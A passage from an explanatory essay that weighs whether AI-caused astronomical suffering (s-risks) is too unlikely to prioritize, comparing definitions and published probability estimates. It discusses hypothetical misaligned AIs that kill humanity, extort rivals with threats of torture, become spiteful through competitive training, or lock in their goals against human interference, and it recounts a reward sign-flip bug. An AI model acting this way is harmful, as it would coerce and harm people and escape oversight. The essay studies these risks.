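# Are AI suffering risks too unlikely or too hard to influence to be a priority?

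## What suffering risks are and the case for working on them

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. The idea matters mostly to people who already care about the far future. Some people who think advanced AI could shape the world for millions of years work to prevent human extinction, because it would end everything good that the future could have held. Others who share that view of AI think some futures would be worse than an empty one, because they would contain enormous numbers of people, animals or conscious machines in torment, and they work to make those futures less likely. The two groups can agree that both outcomes would be disasters and still disagree about which one should get additional researchers and money.

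In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor describe possible futures as a lottery in which preventing extinction buys more tickets. A tiny share of the tickets are utopias, the better ones bring great happiness and perhaps some serious suffering, and the bad ones bring unprecedented suffering. The more someone cares about suffering compared with happiness, the less attractive the tickets look. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* uses the same lottery to make a more conciliatory argument, that reducing s-risks raises the average value of the tickets humanity already holds, whether or not one wants more tickets.

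The literature on s-risks is young. Brian Tomasik wrote the early essays, and Althaus and Gloor credit him with essentially coining the term in 2013. Their article distinguished s-risks from existential risks, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined in 2002 as covering both extinction and a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Max Daniel introduced the idea to a wider audience at a 2017 conference of effective altruists (people who look for ways to do the most good), in the talk on which the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017) is based. Tobias Baumann classified the possible causes in *A typology of s-risks* (2018) and published a book, *Avoiding the Worst*, in 2022. Anthony DiGiovanni set out the whole case in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (2023). Nearly all of this work comes from advocates at two organizations that prioritize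 s-risks, the Center on Long-Term Risk (called the Foundational Research Institute when Daniel spoke) and the Center for Reducing Suffering.

### Three definitions

Daniel defines an s-risk as a risk of intense suffering across the cosmos, in amounts "vastly exceeding" all the suffering on Earth so far. Baumann's book uses almost the same wording. *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (Knutsson, 2025) quotes Baumann's version as the standard explanation. We can call this the historical definition because it compares a possible future with the past. Baumann requires the suffering to exceed today's by several orders of magnitude, so factory farming does not qualify, even though farmers worldwide were killing about 70 billion land animals a year by 2020.

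In the version of their article last edited in 2019, Althaus and Gloor define an s-risk as involving suffering that is "significant relative to expected future suffering". Expected suffering is the sum, over all possible futures, of the suffering in each future multiplied by that future's probability. They count only suffering that life originating on Earth might be able to affect. Because the threshold depends on expected suffering, two people with different forecasts can disagree about whether the same event is an s-risk.

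Many people use "suffering risk" in another sense, to mean an outcome worse than human extinction, according to *S-risks*, a profile by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good.

An example with invented figures shows how the definitions differ. One unit represents all the suffering on Earth up to now. A civilization spread over many star systems contains 1,000 units of severe suffering and a million times as much happiness, and nearly all its members are happy.

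On the historical definition, this civilization is clearly an s-risk. On the relative definition, it depends on what else could happen. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a dreadful future with 100 million units of suffering. That possibility alone brings expected future suffering to a million units, and the happy civilization's 1,000 units are only 0.1% of that, which is hardly significant. If the dreadful future were ruled out and expected suffering were 500 units, the same civilization would be an s-risk. On the worse-than-extinction definition, the answer depends on how much happiness makes up for a given amount of suffering. Someone who requires a thousand units of happiness per unit of suffering will find this civilization far better than extinction, while someone who requires ten million, or who thinks nothing compensates for torment, will find it worse.

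Advocates count some futures that contain both happiness and suffering as s-risks. Knutsson writes that s-risks generally include such futures as long as the suffering is vast and severe. Althaus and Gloor describe an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future with 10³⁵ happy ones, which they call an s-risk but not an existential risk. Whether it passes their own relative test depends on a forecast they do not supply. Daniel treats s-risks as a subclass of existential risks but allows exceptions. For example, if a quarter of the universe were full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness, a person who thought the happiness outweighed the suffering could regard humanity's potential as fulfilled.

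A probability for "s-risk" means little unless its author says which event it describes. 80,000 Hours considers it very likely that the future will contain some suffering, potentially vastly more than Earth has seen, but guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are very unlikely, and much less likely than extinction itself. These estimates are consistent because they describe different events. 80,000 Hours adds that an AI system could kill off humanity, go on developing technology, and still bring about terrible outcomes for animals or digital minds. "Worse than extinction" therefore has to mean worse than an extinction that isn't followed by such outcomes.

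### Three kinds of s-risk

Baumann classifies s-risks by how they would come about, and calls one incidental when the suffering is a by-product of pursuing another goal. The agent is indifferent to the suffering, or would prefer a painless method but will not give up anything to use one. Factory farming follows this pattern on a smaller scale. Daniel uses the stock example of a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It might create sentient "worker" programs and use suffering to steer them, much as pain teaches people not to touch a hot plate. An AI might also simulate huge numbers of minds that can suffer, for instance to predict what other agents will do.

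In an agential s-risk, someone causes suffering on purpose. The familiar human motives are sadism, hatred and revenge, but an AI would not need any of them. Suppose two AI systems compete for resources and only one of them has goals that include preventing suffering. The other can threaten to create suffering unless its rival gives way, and it may carry out the threat if bargaining fails, even though neither system values suffering for its own sake. DiGiovanni classifies such conflicts as agential s-risks. Daniel lists conflict as a separate route and argues that evil intent makes up only a tiny part of what people should worry about. This difference affects estimates, because a person who thinks cruel AI is very unlikely still has to estimate the risk from extortion.

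Natural s-risks arise without any agent causing them. The usual example is wild animals suffering from hunger, disease and predation on a great many planets. AI could contribute only by failing to intervene. An AI in charge of settling space might find such planets and leave them alone for the reasons DiGiovanni gives for future agents in general: indifference, other priorities, or fear of making matters worse. If the AI itself spread wildlife to lifeless planets, Baumann would call that an incidental s-risk. He finds natural s-risks the least worrying of the three types, since nobody has observed life beyond Earth and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on that scale.

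Many of these scenarios require software that can suffer. DiGiovanni calls this idea philosophically controversial, while Daniel says that most contemporary views in the philosophy of mind allow it in principle. Anyone who rejects it can still worry about humans and animals, but must set aside many of the scenarios above. Baumann also warns that all his examples together might account for only a small fraction of s-risks, compared with those nobody has thought of. That is a good reason not to fixate on a particular scenario, but it isn't evidence that the unimagined ones are likely.

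### The premises of the case

DiGiovanni rests the case on three premises and points out a further one that they depend on. The case begins with longtermism, which combines a moral claim (future beings matter and may far outnumber those alive today) with a practical one (people now can predictably make things better for them). The practical claim depends largely on AI. An AI with goals of its own has a reason to make sure that its successors share them, because a successor with different goals would do worse by the AI's present ones. If such a system beat its rivals and shut out human interference, its goals could govern events for a very long time. Philosophers call this lock-in. People today would then need to foresee events only up to the lock-in, and not most of the contingencies of the following million years. DiGiovanni concedes that it might still be very hard to tell which locked-in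 states are dangerous.

The next premise is that reducing the expected amount of intense suffering is a fundamental responsibility and belongs among the top priorities of anyone trying to improve the long-term future. Suffering-focused moral views directly support this premise. People with other views can accept it because they doubt their own values, or because they think preventing suffering takes fewer resources than creating flourishing. A utopia needs many things to go right together, and fewer may be needed to avoid a future of intense suffering. But classical utilitarians can reasonably reject the premise if they think a very good future is likely enough and s-risks are rare enough.

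Someone who accepts the argument so far might still prefer to work on the ordinary suffering that a typical future would contain. DiGiovanni's case for focusing on the worst futures instead depends on two claims. The first is that a fairly small set of factors accounts for much of expected future suffering, and that people now have some influence over those factors. The second is that turning the worst futures into typical ones would achieve much more than removing the suffering from typical ones. He supports the second claim by arguing that future people may well deal with disease and poverty without our help, and that today's suffering is small compared with what a civilization settling space could produce.

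Suppose, as an invented example, that a typical future contains 10 units of suffering and one future in a hundred contains 100,000, where one unit again stands for all suffering on Earth so far. Removing all suffering from the typical future prevents about 10 units. Turning the worst future into a typical one prevents nearly 100,000 units, but that future has only a 1% chance of happening, so the expected reduction is about 1,000 units, a hundred times as much. If the worst future had a one-in-a-million chance instead, the expected reduction would be about a tenth of a unit, a hundredth of what removing all suffering from the typical future would prevent.

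The worst-case premise therefore also assumes that these futures are likely enough to matter in practice. DiGiovanni acknowledges this openly, and a note to the *Beginner's guide* adds that nobody has presented a case that s-risks are highly probable. He claims only that they might be too likely to disregard.

The usual objections target different parts of the argument. People who call s-risks too improbable deny this implicit premise that they are likely enough to matter. Those who call them too speculative doubt that anyone has enough evidence to estimate the probability, and so doubt that it should drive a decision. If s-risks are too hard to influence, the practical half of longtermism fails, and so does the assumption that people today can affect the few factors behind the worst futures. All of these objections are compatible with the moral importance of suffering. The claim that hardly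 anyone works on s-risks supports the practical argument that suffering takes few resources to prevent, because nobody has yet taken the easiest opportunities.

### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Daniel rejects the argument that, because s-risks are the worst risks, preventing them is the best thing to do. Priority also depends on how likely an outcome is, how far anyone can prevent it, and how many people are already trying, and its severity does not settle any of these.

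80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* combines such considerations into a product of three factors:

- Scale is the good that would come from solving the whole problem.
- Tractability, which 80,000 Hours call solvability, is the fraction of the problem that a doubling of resources would solve.
- Neglectedness reflects how few resources the problem already gets, and so how large a percentage increase one extra person or dollar represents.

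Multiplied together, they give the good done per extra person or dollar. Suppose that solving a problem is worth a million units of good, that doubling the effort would solve 1% of it, and that 100 people work on it. One more person increases the effort by 1%, which solves roughly 0.01% of the problem, and that is worth 100 units. If 10,000 people already worked on it, the same newcomer would add 1 unit. (The calculation assumes that small increases in effort solve proportionally small parts of the problem, which may fail for a young field with few established methods.)

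The scale of a risk has to include its probability. Removing a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a billion units is worth a million units in expectation. Scale is therefore smaller when the outcome is unlikely, and tractability is lower when the outcome is hard to influence. If either is zero, work on the problem has no value, however few people are doing it. Tractability can even be negative, if well-meant work makes the outcome more likely.

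An estimate of the problem's scale also has to use the probability and the badness of the same event. A future with more suffering than all of history might still be a mostly happy galaxy. Multiplying the probability of such a future by the badness of an outcome worse than extinction would overstate the scale, perhaps by many orders of magnitude.

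## The probability estimates that have been published

Very few people have put a number on the probability of an s-risk. A few estimates are public, although one reply to a request for them on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people in that movement, said there were none. These estimates are mostly in comment threads, and most were offered as guesses. Other writers have compared s-risks with extinction without giving a number.

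### Guesses about s-risks in general

In 2017 a user of LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, suggested that an s-risk could be more than a million times worse than an ordinary existential catastrophe without being a million times less likely, and asked why everybody shouldn't work on s-risks. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that he did not accept the "million times worse" figure, and guessed that s-risks were about 100 times less likely than ordinary existential catastrophes.

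Christiano's figure is a ratio, and he gave no probability for the existential catastrophe. It is also unclear exactly what event the figure describes. He thought that most of the scenarios under discussion were unlikely to produce "optimized suffering", which presumably means suffering that some agent creates as efficiently as it can. He added that even people who care only about preventing suffering should ignore everything except optimized suffering. His figure therefore probably describes something much narrower than a future with more suffering than in all of history.

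The other half of the ratio is also ambiguous. The thread was about existential risk, which is broader than extinction, but the commenters mostly had in mind an AI that kills everyone. If someone gives existential catastrophe a 20% chance and extinction a 10% chance, Christiano's ratio yields 0.2% when applied to existential catastrophe and 0.1% when applied to extinction.

*Why aren't more of us working to prevent AI hell*, a LessWrong post written after the release of GPT-4, puts the absolute probability of s-risks at 0.1% to 10%. The estimate covers the period from the time of writing until shortly after superintelligence arrives. Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy, *Why are we so complacent about AI hell*, call the author Dawn. Dawn puts the chance of a multipolar takeoff, in which several AI systems become very powerful at around the same time, at maybe 90%, and guesses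 that s-risks are 1–10% as likely as that. Multiplying the two gives 0.9% to 9%. Dawn does not explain why the bottom of the stated range is nine times lower than the product.

Suffering on a cosmic scale could hardly happen that soon, so the figure presumably covers events that would lead to it, such as a war between AIs or the lock-in of a dystopia.

Later in the discussion, Dawn makes a "wild guess" that an s-risk is about a tenth as likely as a multipolar takeoff. Combined with the 90% estimate for a multipolar takeoff, this gives 9%. Dawn also says that other people might give s-risks low priority because they think s-risks are a tenth as likely as *extinction*, which for most people would be a much smaller number. Dawn answers that a factor of ten would not be decisive.

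One commenter thought the 10% estimate for a multipolar takeoff was high, and asked how a conflict between misaligned AIs would lead to suffering. An AI that cares only about paperclips has no reason to give in to a threat of torture. Dawn agreed that the worry was about AIs that are almost aligned with human values, or at least appear to be. The estimate therefore assumes that at least one of the powerful AIs cares about suffering, or seems to.

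The highest estimate is second-hand and has no number. Kaj Sotala said on a podcast about the Foundational Research Institute's work that some people there thought risks of extreme suffering might be even more probable than extinction. He added that this depended on many assumptions.

### Estimates for a single route

Some of the smallest numbers concern one particular way that things could go wrong.

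A bug at OpenAI once flipped the sign of the reward used to train a language model, so the training favoured whatever human raters disliked. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of a penalty that kept the model's text natural. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model quickly learned to write only that.

*Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, an online discussion of this episode, considers whether such a mistake could make a far more powerful AI maximize the opposite of human values. It appears to be the source of an estimate of 1 in 30,000, give or take a factor of ten, that a later LessWrong writer credits to the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo.

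The number came from an exchange in which one participant argued that developers would switch the system off, as OpenAI had done, because the AI would not learn fast enough to stop them. Another, apparently Kokotajlo, answered that this argument had lowered his estimate by about a factor of ten. Asked what his estimate had been before, he said he hadn't had a specific number in mind, but in retrospect would probably have said 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten. Dividing by ten gives 1 in 30,000, with a range from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 300,000.

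He had some evidence, since the error had already happened once, in an important system at a major AI company. He thought greater care in future would reduce the chance of a disaster by only about a factor of ten. He agreed with the other participant that people would probably catch such a bug in time.

The participant who had argued for the off switch put the risk at under one in a million. That figure is for a different event, in which an AI that starts out knowing nothing trains on the reversed objective and kills everyone before anyone notices. It excludes the case where developers insert a goal into an already very capable system. The participant thought that case could go wrong in the way described but seriously doubted it would arise. The figure also partly reflects caution about tiny probabilities. The same person would give roughly the same odds that a mugger claiming to be God was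 telling the truth, because hardly anyone can make a million such judgments and be wrong only once.

A third participant thought the probability of the sign error leading to disaster was close to zero, since everything else about the AI would have to work almost perfectly. But this participant thought a terrible outcome might be nearly certain if people built advanced AI from digital copies of human brains and put those copies through harsh selection.

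The smallest number of all comes from another LessWrong contributor, who considered what would follow if a misaligned AI's goals were essentially random. One standard way to assign probabilities in that situation, the Solomonoff prior, favours simple possibilities. The probability roughly halves with each additional bit in the shortest computer program that would specify the possibility. If a scenario in which an AI simulates sentient minds takes at least 200 bits to specify, its prior probability is at most

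2⁻²⁰⁰ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁶¹.

The contributor thought 200 bits was probably too few, which would make the probability even lower. Even enormous stakes might not make up for odds this low. Bostrom has estimated that the far future could contain 10⁵⁸ centuries of simulated human life, or 10⁶⁰ years. Multiplying those years by the probability implied by 200 bits gives less than one expected year.

This calculation is only a starting point, and its author did not treat it as final. People train AI systems on human data and human tasks, so the systems' goals are unlikely to be random. An AI might also simulate minds as a means to some other goal, in which case it matters much less how complex a goal of simulating them for their own sake would be.

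### Comparisons with extinction in words

Max Daniel argued in his 2017 talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk that s-risks are "not much more unlikely" than AI-related extinction. His main reason was that they require no technology beyond what people worried about AI already expect. He was using the historical definition, under which an s-risk need not be worse than extinction.

Daniel also thought it very unlikely that anyone would build an AI whose ultimate goal is suffering, so his claim is compatible with a tiny probability of an AI that reverses human values.

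DiGiovanni, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk six years later, says that the *worst* s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. He does not specify how bad an s-risk must be to count among the worst, and he does not compare s-risks in general with extinction. His statement and Daniel's could both be true if moderately bad s-risks are fairly likely and the most extreme ones are rare.

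80,000 Hours guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction, but says it is hard to know because so few people have studied s-risks. It gives no probability for the broader category of futures with more suffering than Earth has seen so far.

### Surveys and other numbers that come close

Many more people have given a probability of doom from AI, or p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes this as shorthand for a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and adds that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. A p(doom) figure alone does not show how much of the probability is for futures full of suffering. A figure of 20% might cover only quick extinction, or it might include a few percentage points for such futures.

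Surveys of experts have the same problem. AI Impacts, a research group, asks machine-learning researchers to suppose that human-level AI will exist and to divide 100% probability among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity. The worst, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", merges extinction with other extremely bad outcomes. Its median probability was 5% in the survey of 2,778 researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues published in January 2024. The edition published in September 2026 also merges these outcomes.

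The probability of s-risks could be higher than the 5% assigned to "extremely bad" outcomes, because the question asks about effects on humanity. A researcher who expects people to flourish while vast numbers of animals or digital minds suffer could reasonably choose "extremely good". The 5% would therefore leave out some s-risks, and nobody knows how much of it consists of suffering rather than extinction.

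Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad's 2025 expert forecasts are closer in subject, since they cover digital minds (computer systems that have experiences of their own) and their welfare. They help estimate the likelihood of a precondition for many s-risk scenarios, but not the probability of an s-risk itself. An expert who expects most digital minds to live well could put the chance of a disaster at 1% or at one in a million. Digital minds could also suffer on a scale that is serious but far from astronomical.

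In an online discussion of s-risks, one participant gave less than a 10% chance that the wisest people in effective altruism, after a year of research, would judge the future to be bad in expectation under classical utilitarianism, which weighs happiness and suffering about equally. Someone can be confident that the future's expected value is positive and still assign a substantial probability to an s-risk, because expected value also includes the good futures.

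### The estimates side by side

The table leaves out the surveys and p(doom), which measure other things.

| Who | What the estimate describes | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2017 | S-risks, probably optimized suffering | About 100 times less likely than existential catastrophe | Guess in a comment |
| Dawn, *Why aren't more of us working to prevent AI hell* | S-risks up to shortly after superintelligence | 0.1–10% | Guess, starting from a 90% chance of multipolar takeoff |
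| Dawn, *Why are we so complacent about AI hell* | S-risks, mainly from conflict involving almost-aligned AIs | A tenth as likely as a multipolar takeoff | "Wild guess" |
| Sotala, reporting others | Extreme suffering | Perhaps more likely than extinction | Unnamed people's views, dependent on many assumptions |
| Daniel, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2017 | Severe suffering vastly exceeding all of Earth's so far | Not much less likely than AI-related extinction | Argument from expected technologies |
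| DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2023 | The worst s-risks | Much less likely than extinction | Judgment, no figure |
| 80,000 Hours | Outcomes worse than extinction | Much less likely than extinction | Guess, no figure |
| Kokotajlo, apparently in *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* | An AI that maximizes the opposite of human values because of a sign error | 1 in 30,000, give or take a factor of ten | One past bug, adjusted for a counterargument |
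| Another participant in *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* | An untrained AI given a reversed objective kills everyone before anyone notices | Under 1 in a million | Developers would switch it off |
| A LessWrong contributor | A misaligned AI with random goals simulates sentient minds | Below 10⁻⁶⁰ | Assumed complexity of at least 200 bits |

Ratios are hard to compare with absolute probabilities until someone supplies a probability for extinction. Take 10% as an example, and treat Christiano's ratio as a comparison with extinction:

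- A hundredth of extinction risk: 10% × 1/100 = 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000.
- A tenth of extinction risk: 10% × 1/10 = 1%, or 1 in 100.

Both results are calculations, and nobody has published either as an estimate. If the extinction risk were 1%, both would be a tenth as large.

A higher estimate of extinction risk does not always imply a proportionally higher estimate of s-risk. If a researcher raises their estimate of extinction risk from 10% to 50% because they conclude that misaligned AIs would almost always kill everyone quickly, their estimate of s-risk might stay the same. It might even fall, if some of the AIs they used to expect would have kept people alive and made them suffer. If they instead conclude that misaligned AIs of every kind are more likely, both estimates could rise. A ratio published in 2017 reflects its author's view of extinction risk at the time, so it may not apply to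 a p(doom) from 2026.

The conversion helps show which estimates conflict. Kokotajlo's 1 in 30,000 is about 0.003%, roughly 30 times lower than the 0.1% we get from Christiano's ratio. But Kokotajlo was estimating the risk from one cause, sign errors, while Christiano was estimating a whole class of outcomes. They could both be right, in which case sign errors would make up about 3% of the risk.

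### Definitions and disagreement

The estimates in the table range from 10⁻⁶⁰ to 10%, a span of 59 orders of magnitude, and most of that range exists because they describe different events. The figures for sign errors and random goals should be far smaller than a figure for all s-risks, because they leave out most of the ways an s-risk could happen. Adding up the probabilities of a few such routes would not give a total either, since the list of routes is incomplete.

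The same person could give a low or a high probability of an s-risk from AI, depending on whether the question includes people misusing AI. A commenter on *Why are we so complacent about AI hell* saw no realistic scenario in which an AI would be motivated to produce suffering, and thought it unlikely to produce much by accident. But the commenter thought it likely, on the current path, that human sadists would torture digital minds for fun, and called this a serious s-risk. Because computers could run the victims very fast and in parallel, the commenter thought it might be many times worse than factory farming.

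The Center on Long-Term Risk has also changed its definition. Lukas Gloor has explained that he and his colleagues did so partly because the old version could include a galaxy-wide utopia in which people still had occasional headaches. A high probability under the old definition might therefore be little evidence that the futures they worried about most were likely.

The spread is much smaller without the estimates that cover only a single route. Christiano's ratio gives 0.1% if extinction has a 10% chance, and Dawn's wild guess is 9%, which is 90 times higher. Some of the gap probably comes from different definitions, because Christiano seems to have had optimized suffering in mind, while Dawn was thinking of conflicts that might cause extreme suffering without maximizing it. Neither defined the event precisely enough to show how much of the gap this explains.

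Some of it must be real disagreement, though. The commenter who thought Dawn's estimate of a tenth was too high was considering the same event, and doubted that conflict between AIs would cause the suffering. The participants in the discussion of sign errors differed by at least a factor of 30 after hearing each other's arguments, although the lower figure described a narrower event.

The verbal estimates widen the spread further, because readers have to decide how large "much less likely" is. If the extinction risk is 10%, Daniel's "not much more unlikely" means about 3% to a reader who assumes a factor of three, while 80,000 Hours' "much less likely" means 0.1% to a reader who assumes a factor of 100. A reader who assumes a factor of ten for both phrases gets 1% from each, so the estimates no longer appear to disagree.

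### How independent the estimates are

These ten estimates should count as fewer than ten separate pieces of evidence, because many of the people who made them are connected. Daniel and DiGiovanni wrote for the same organization. Dawn recommends Baumann's book, and 80,000 Hours recommends both Baumann's writing and Daniel's talk. Christiano was commenting on an article that introduced s-risks to many of the people in the thread. Two of the figures in the table come from people arguing with each other in a single discussion, and one of them changed his number because of the other's argument. Several of the authors could easily share a mistake, such as overlooking the same important cause of suffering or taking the same unrealistic scenario seriously.

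People who have devoted their careers to s-risks also have a reason to find them plausible. By Gloor's account, he and others started working on s-risks because of how bad such outcomes would be in theory, not because they seemed especially likely, and then looked for scenarios that could lead to them. Gloor warns that this approach invites confirmation bias and the winner's curse, in which the risks ranked highest tend to be those whose importance researchers have overestimated. DiGiovanni's admission that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction is more persuasive because it comes from an advocate.

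Commitments can also push estimates down. 80,000 Hours says it focuses more on extinction partly because the probability is low, and having made that choice gives it some reason to find the probability low. Christiano works on alignment, and in the comment that contains his estimate, he says he would like to avoid wider adoption of suffering-focused views, which he considers relatively bad for people who weigh suffering and pleasure more traditionally. These commitments don't show that either of them got the probability wrong.

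Dawn has a different reason for not needing a precise estimate. Leaving probability aside, Dawn thinks work on s-risks is 10¹² times better than other work on existential risks. With a multiplier that large, whether the probability is 0.1% or 10% makes no practical difference to Dawn, though it could change what someone chooses to work on if their multiplier is closer to 100.

Averaging the numbers would not solve these problems. The ordinary average of 0.1% and 9% is about 4.6%, while the geometric mean, which gives equal weight to a tenfold increase and a tenfold decrease, is about 0.9%. The result therefore varies by a factor of about five depending on the method, and neither average describes an event that Christiano or Dawn was estimating.

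## Is large-scale suffering from AI too improbable?

Powerful people or AIs could cause large-scale suffering out of indifference, or threaten it to get something else. Sceptics who think suffering risks are too improbable usually picture an AI that wants people to suffer. They have good arguments that such an AI is unlikely, but those arguments do much less to rule out suffering from indifference or threats.

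### Most goals have nothing to do with suffering

An AI could have any of an enormous number of goals, and very few involve suffering. An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible might kill everyone to get resources or to stop them from switching it off, but it would gain nothing from keeping them alive and suffering. DiGiovanni accepts this in the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide, writing that most alignment failures probably wouldn't produce an AI that aims to increase suffering.

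In an extreme version of the argument, the chance for an AI with random goals is less than 10⁻⁶⁰, because it halves once for each of 200 bits. The same reasoning would rule out most of what AI developers already do. A program that writes good French surely takes far more than 200 bits to specify, so a random draw would practically never produce one, but developers produce such programs all the time by training them on French.

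What matters is how many bits a goal still needs once we count what the training data already supply. Suppose, purely for illustration, that human text supplies 190 of the 200 bits. The remaining ten give a probability of

2⁻¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 1,000.

If the text supplies only 150 bits, the probability is about 1 in 10¹⁵. Nobody knows how to measure this for a goal like simulating minds, so we can't conclude from the complexity argument that the probability is tiny. Rejecting the argument doesn't show that the probability is large, either.

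A misaligned successor to today's chatbots might well have goals that involve humans in some way, because of how companies train these systems. When current systems fail, they usually pursue something that correlated with their training target, and most of those targets have to do with people. Bostrom suggested in 2014 that a programmer in a hurry would give an AI a simple, meaningless goal because such goals are easier to code, but companies now train chatbots on human writing and human ratings.

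Much more would have to happen for that to lead to misery. An AI that had learned to value approving messages, for example, could write them itself without any humans. It would also be a mistake to put the probability that its goals involve humans at 50% just because they either do or don't.

An indifferent AI could cause suffering as a means to something else, as with the worker programs and simulated minds in Daniel's examples. The paperclip-maker has a reason to limit such suffering, because any computer that runs simulations is one it hasn't turned into paperclips. Bostrom expected such an AI to discard its simulations once it had learned what it needed from them. Gloor has pointed out that AIs with easily satisfied goals are an exception. An AI whose only goal is to protect a single paperclip would have vast resources to spare for any computations that might help.

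The probability also depends a lot on how hard it is to design useful minds that don't suffer. DiGiovanni considers an s-risk from forced digital labour unlikely by default if this turns out to be easy, but some agents may not make the effort if it is hard.

### Hardly anyone wants suffering

People and animals generally seek happiness and avoid pain. 80,000 Hours suggests that this deep asymmetry might keep s-risks rare, and that there may be strong incentives to prevent them. But it adds that life may not have improved continually over history.

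The asymmetry mainly helps beings who have some power over what happens to them. Chickens also try to avoid pain, but they have little power over how farmers treat them. According to figures DiGiovanni cites, farmers have killed at least 10 billion land animals a year for meat since 1970. Hardly any of those farmers wanted animals to suffer. Similarly, slaveholders wanted cheap labour and gave little moral weight to the people they enslaved.

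Digital minds could end up in the same position. In *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024) compare four futures, defined by whether advanced AIs are conscious and whether society believes they are. They judge the worst to be the one where AIs are conscious but society believes they are not. People could then unknowingly cause suffering on an unprecedented scale, possibly more than humans now cause animals. The researchers' assessment is qualitative, and they don't estimate a probability. But incentives offer little protection in this future, because the suffering can happen without anyone wanting it, and the people in charge have no particular reason to look for it.

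A sceptic can answer that people have extended moral concern to more beings over time, and that cultivated meat might end factory farming. If this trend extended to digital minds, indifference would be less dangerous. But factory farming expanded during the same decades, so wider moral concern can coexist with much more suffering.

Some people want others to suffer. Psychologists have found that sadism tends to occur with psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a cynical and manipulative way of dealing with people). DiGiovanni infers that people who want to cause suffering may be unusually good at manipulating others and unusually keen on power. If one of them used advanced AI to establish a stable regime, the cruelty could go on indefinitely.

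There have been many cruel rulers, but we can't infer from history how many victims one of them would choose in a world of plenty. When giving everyone a good life takes almost none of the available resources, even a fairly sadistic dictator might torment some thousands of enemies and leave everyone else alone. That would be horrifying, but far too small to count as an s-risk.

A wish for revenge is more common than sadism. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define a spiteful agent as one with an intrinsic motivation to frustrate other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions. They think an unconditional preference for harming others is rare in humans, but a preference for punishing perceived wrongdoers is ubiquitous. They cite a review of research suggesting that people often take revenge in ways that make no sense as deterrence. Various belief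 systems have also included eternal torment as a punishment for sinners. A ruler with that idea of justice could cause extreme suffering while believing it was just.

Macé and colleagues also describe how training could make an AI spiteful without anyone intending it. If developers keep whichever of two competing AIs scores higher, an AI with 5 points can beat a rival with 6 by giving up 1 point to destroy 3 of the rival's, which leaves it ahead by 4 to 3. Repeated selection of this kind could favour AIs that value harming rivals for its own sake. A reputation for spite can also be an advantage, since others may give in to an agent that is willing to hurt itself in order to hurt them. An AI that imitates people might also copy their vengefulness.

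Training might also fail to correct punishments that are far too harsh. If a threat of permanent retaliation keeps every agent cooperative throughout training, no agent carries out the threat, so training never penalizes it. These mechanisms are all theoretical. The three researchers say that evidence about how much ordinary AI training encourages spite would change how important they think the problem is.

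Conflict between AIs could lead to suffering even if neither side is spiteful, but a threat of torture has several preconditions. At least one AI has to care about suffering. A rival has to become powerful before the first AI takes full control, and then has to prefer this kind of threat to its other options. If the intended victims are simulations, it also has to convince its target that they are conscious. If each of these four conditions had a 30% chance given the ones before it, all four would hold with a probability of

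0.3⁴ ≈ 0.8%,

and the rival would still have to carry out its threat on an enormous scale. The 30% is invented, but anyone who finds the scenario vivid should do this sort of multiplication.

A capable AI might also adopt a policy of never giving in to threats, which would leave its rivals with little to gain from making them. DiGiovanni agrees that AIs would have an incentive to avoid conflicts that leave all of them worse off, but replies that people have this incentive too, and that the well-studied causes of war between rational parties would also apply to AIs. One of these causes is uncertainty about how the other side will bargain. An AI that wrongly thinks its opponent is bluffing can start a conflict that neither wanted.

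### The band between failure and success

The near-miss scenario has a separate problem. Suppose that aligning an AI means getting information about human values into it, bit by bit. Describing a really good world takes many thousands of bits because such a world is complicated. Describing its exact opposite, a hell, takes about the same number, since only the sign changes. Developers who can't specify the good world therefore can't specify the hell either, and will probably get an AI with more or less random preferences, which kills everyone quickly. To get the hell by accident, developers would have to succeed almost completely at specifying the good world, leave the system unprotected against a reversed sign, and then somehow reverse it.

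This is a good argument against accidentally building an AI that maximizes the opposite of human values. It is weaker against other near misses, because it treats alignment as nearly all or nothing. Some researchers think that even a roughly aligned AI would keep people alive. If they are right, there is a wide range of outcomes between failure and success in which an AI cares about people, but not in quite the right way. DiGiovanni cites Bostrom's example of an AI that values sentient minds but has a mistaken idea of happiness, and so creates as many suffering minds as it can without its values ever having been reversed.

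Avoiding suffering may be such a basic human value that even an AI with a rough copy of our values would share it. This seems plausible for a person screaming in pain, but less so for a digital mind whose inner states nobody knows how to read. Some human moral codes also treat certain kinds of suffering as deserved.

Sceptics can also argue that if an AI pursued slightly wrong values to an extreme, the outcome would be so strange that the AI would have no use for people in any condition. Extinction would then again be the likely result. Nobody has been able to observe what happens when an AI pursues its values that far, so both sides are relying mostly on intuition.

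The narrow-band argument also leaves out misuse. If alignment succeeds, the AI does what its controllers ask. Even if the argument is right about accidents, an authoritarian or xenophobic government with an obedient superintelligence would still be a concern.

### Do many unlikely routes add up?

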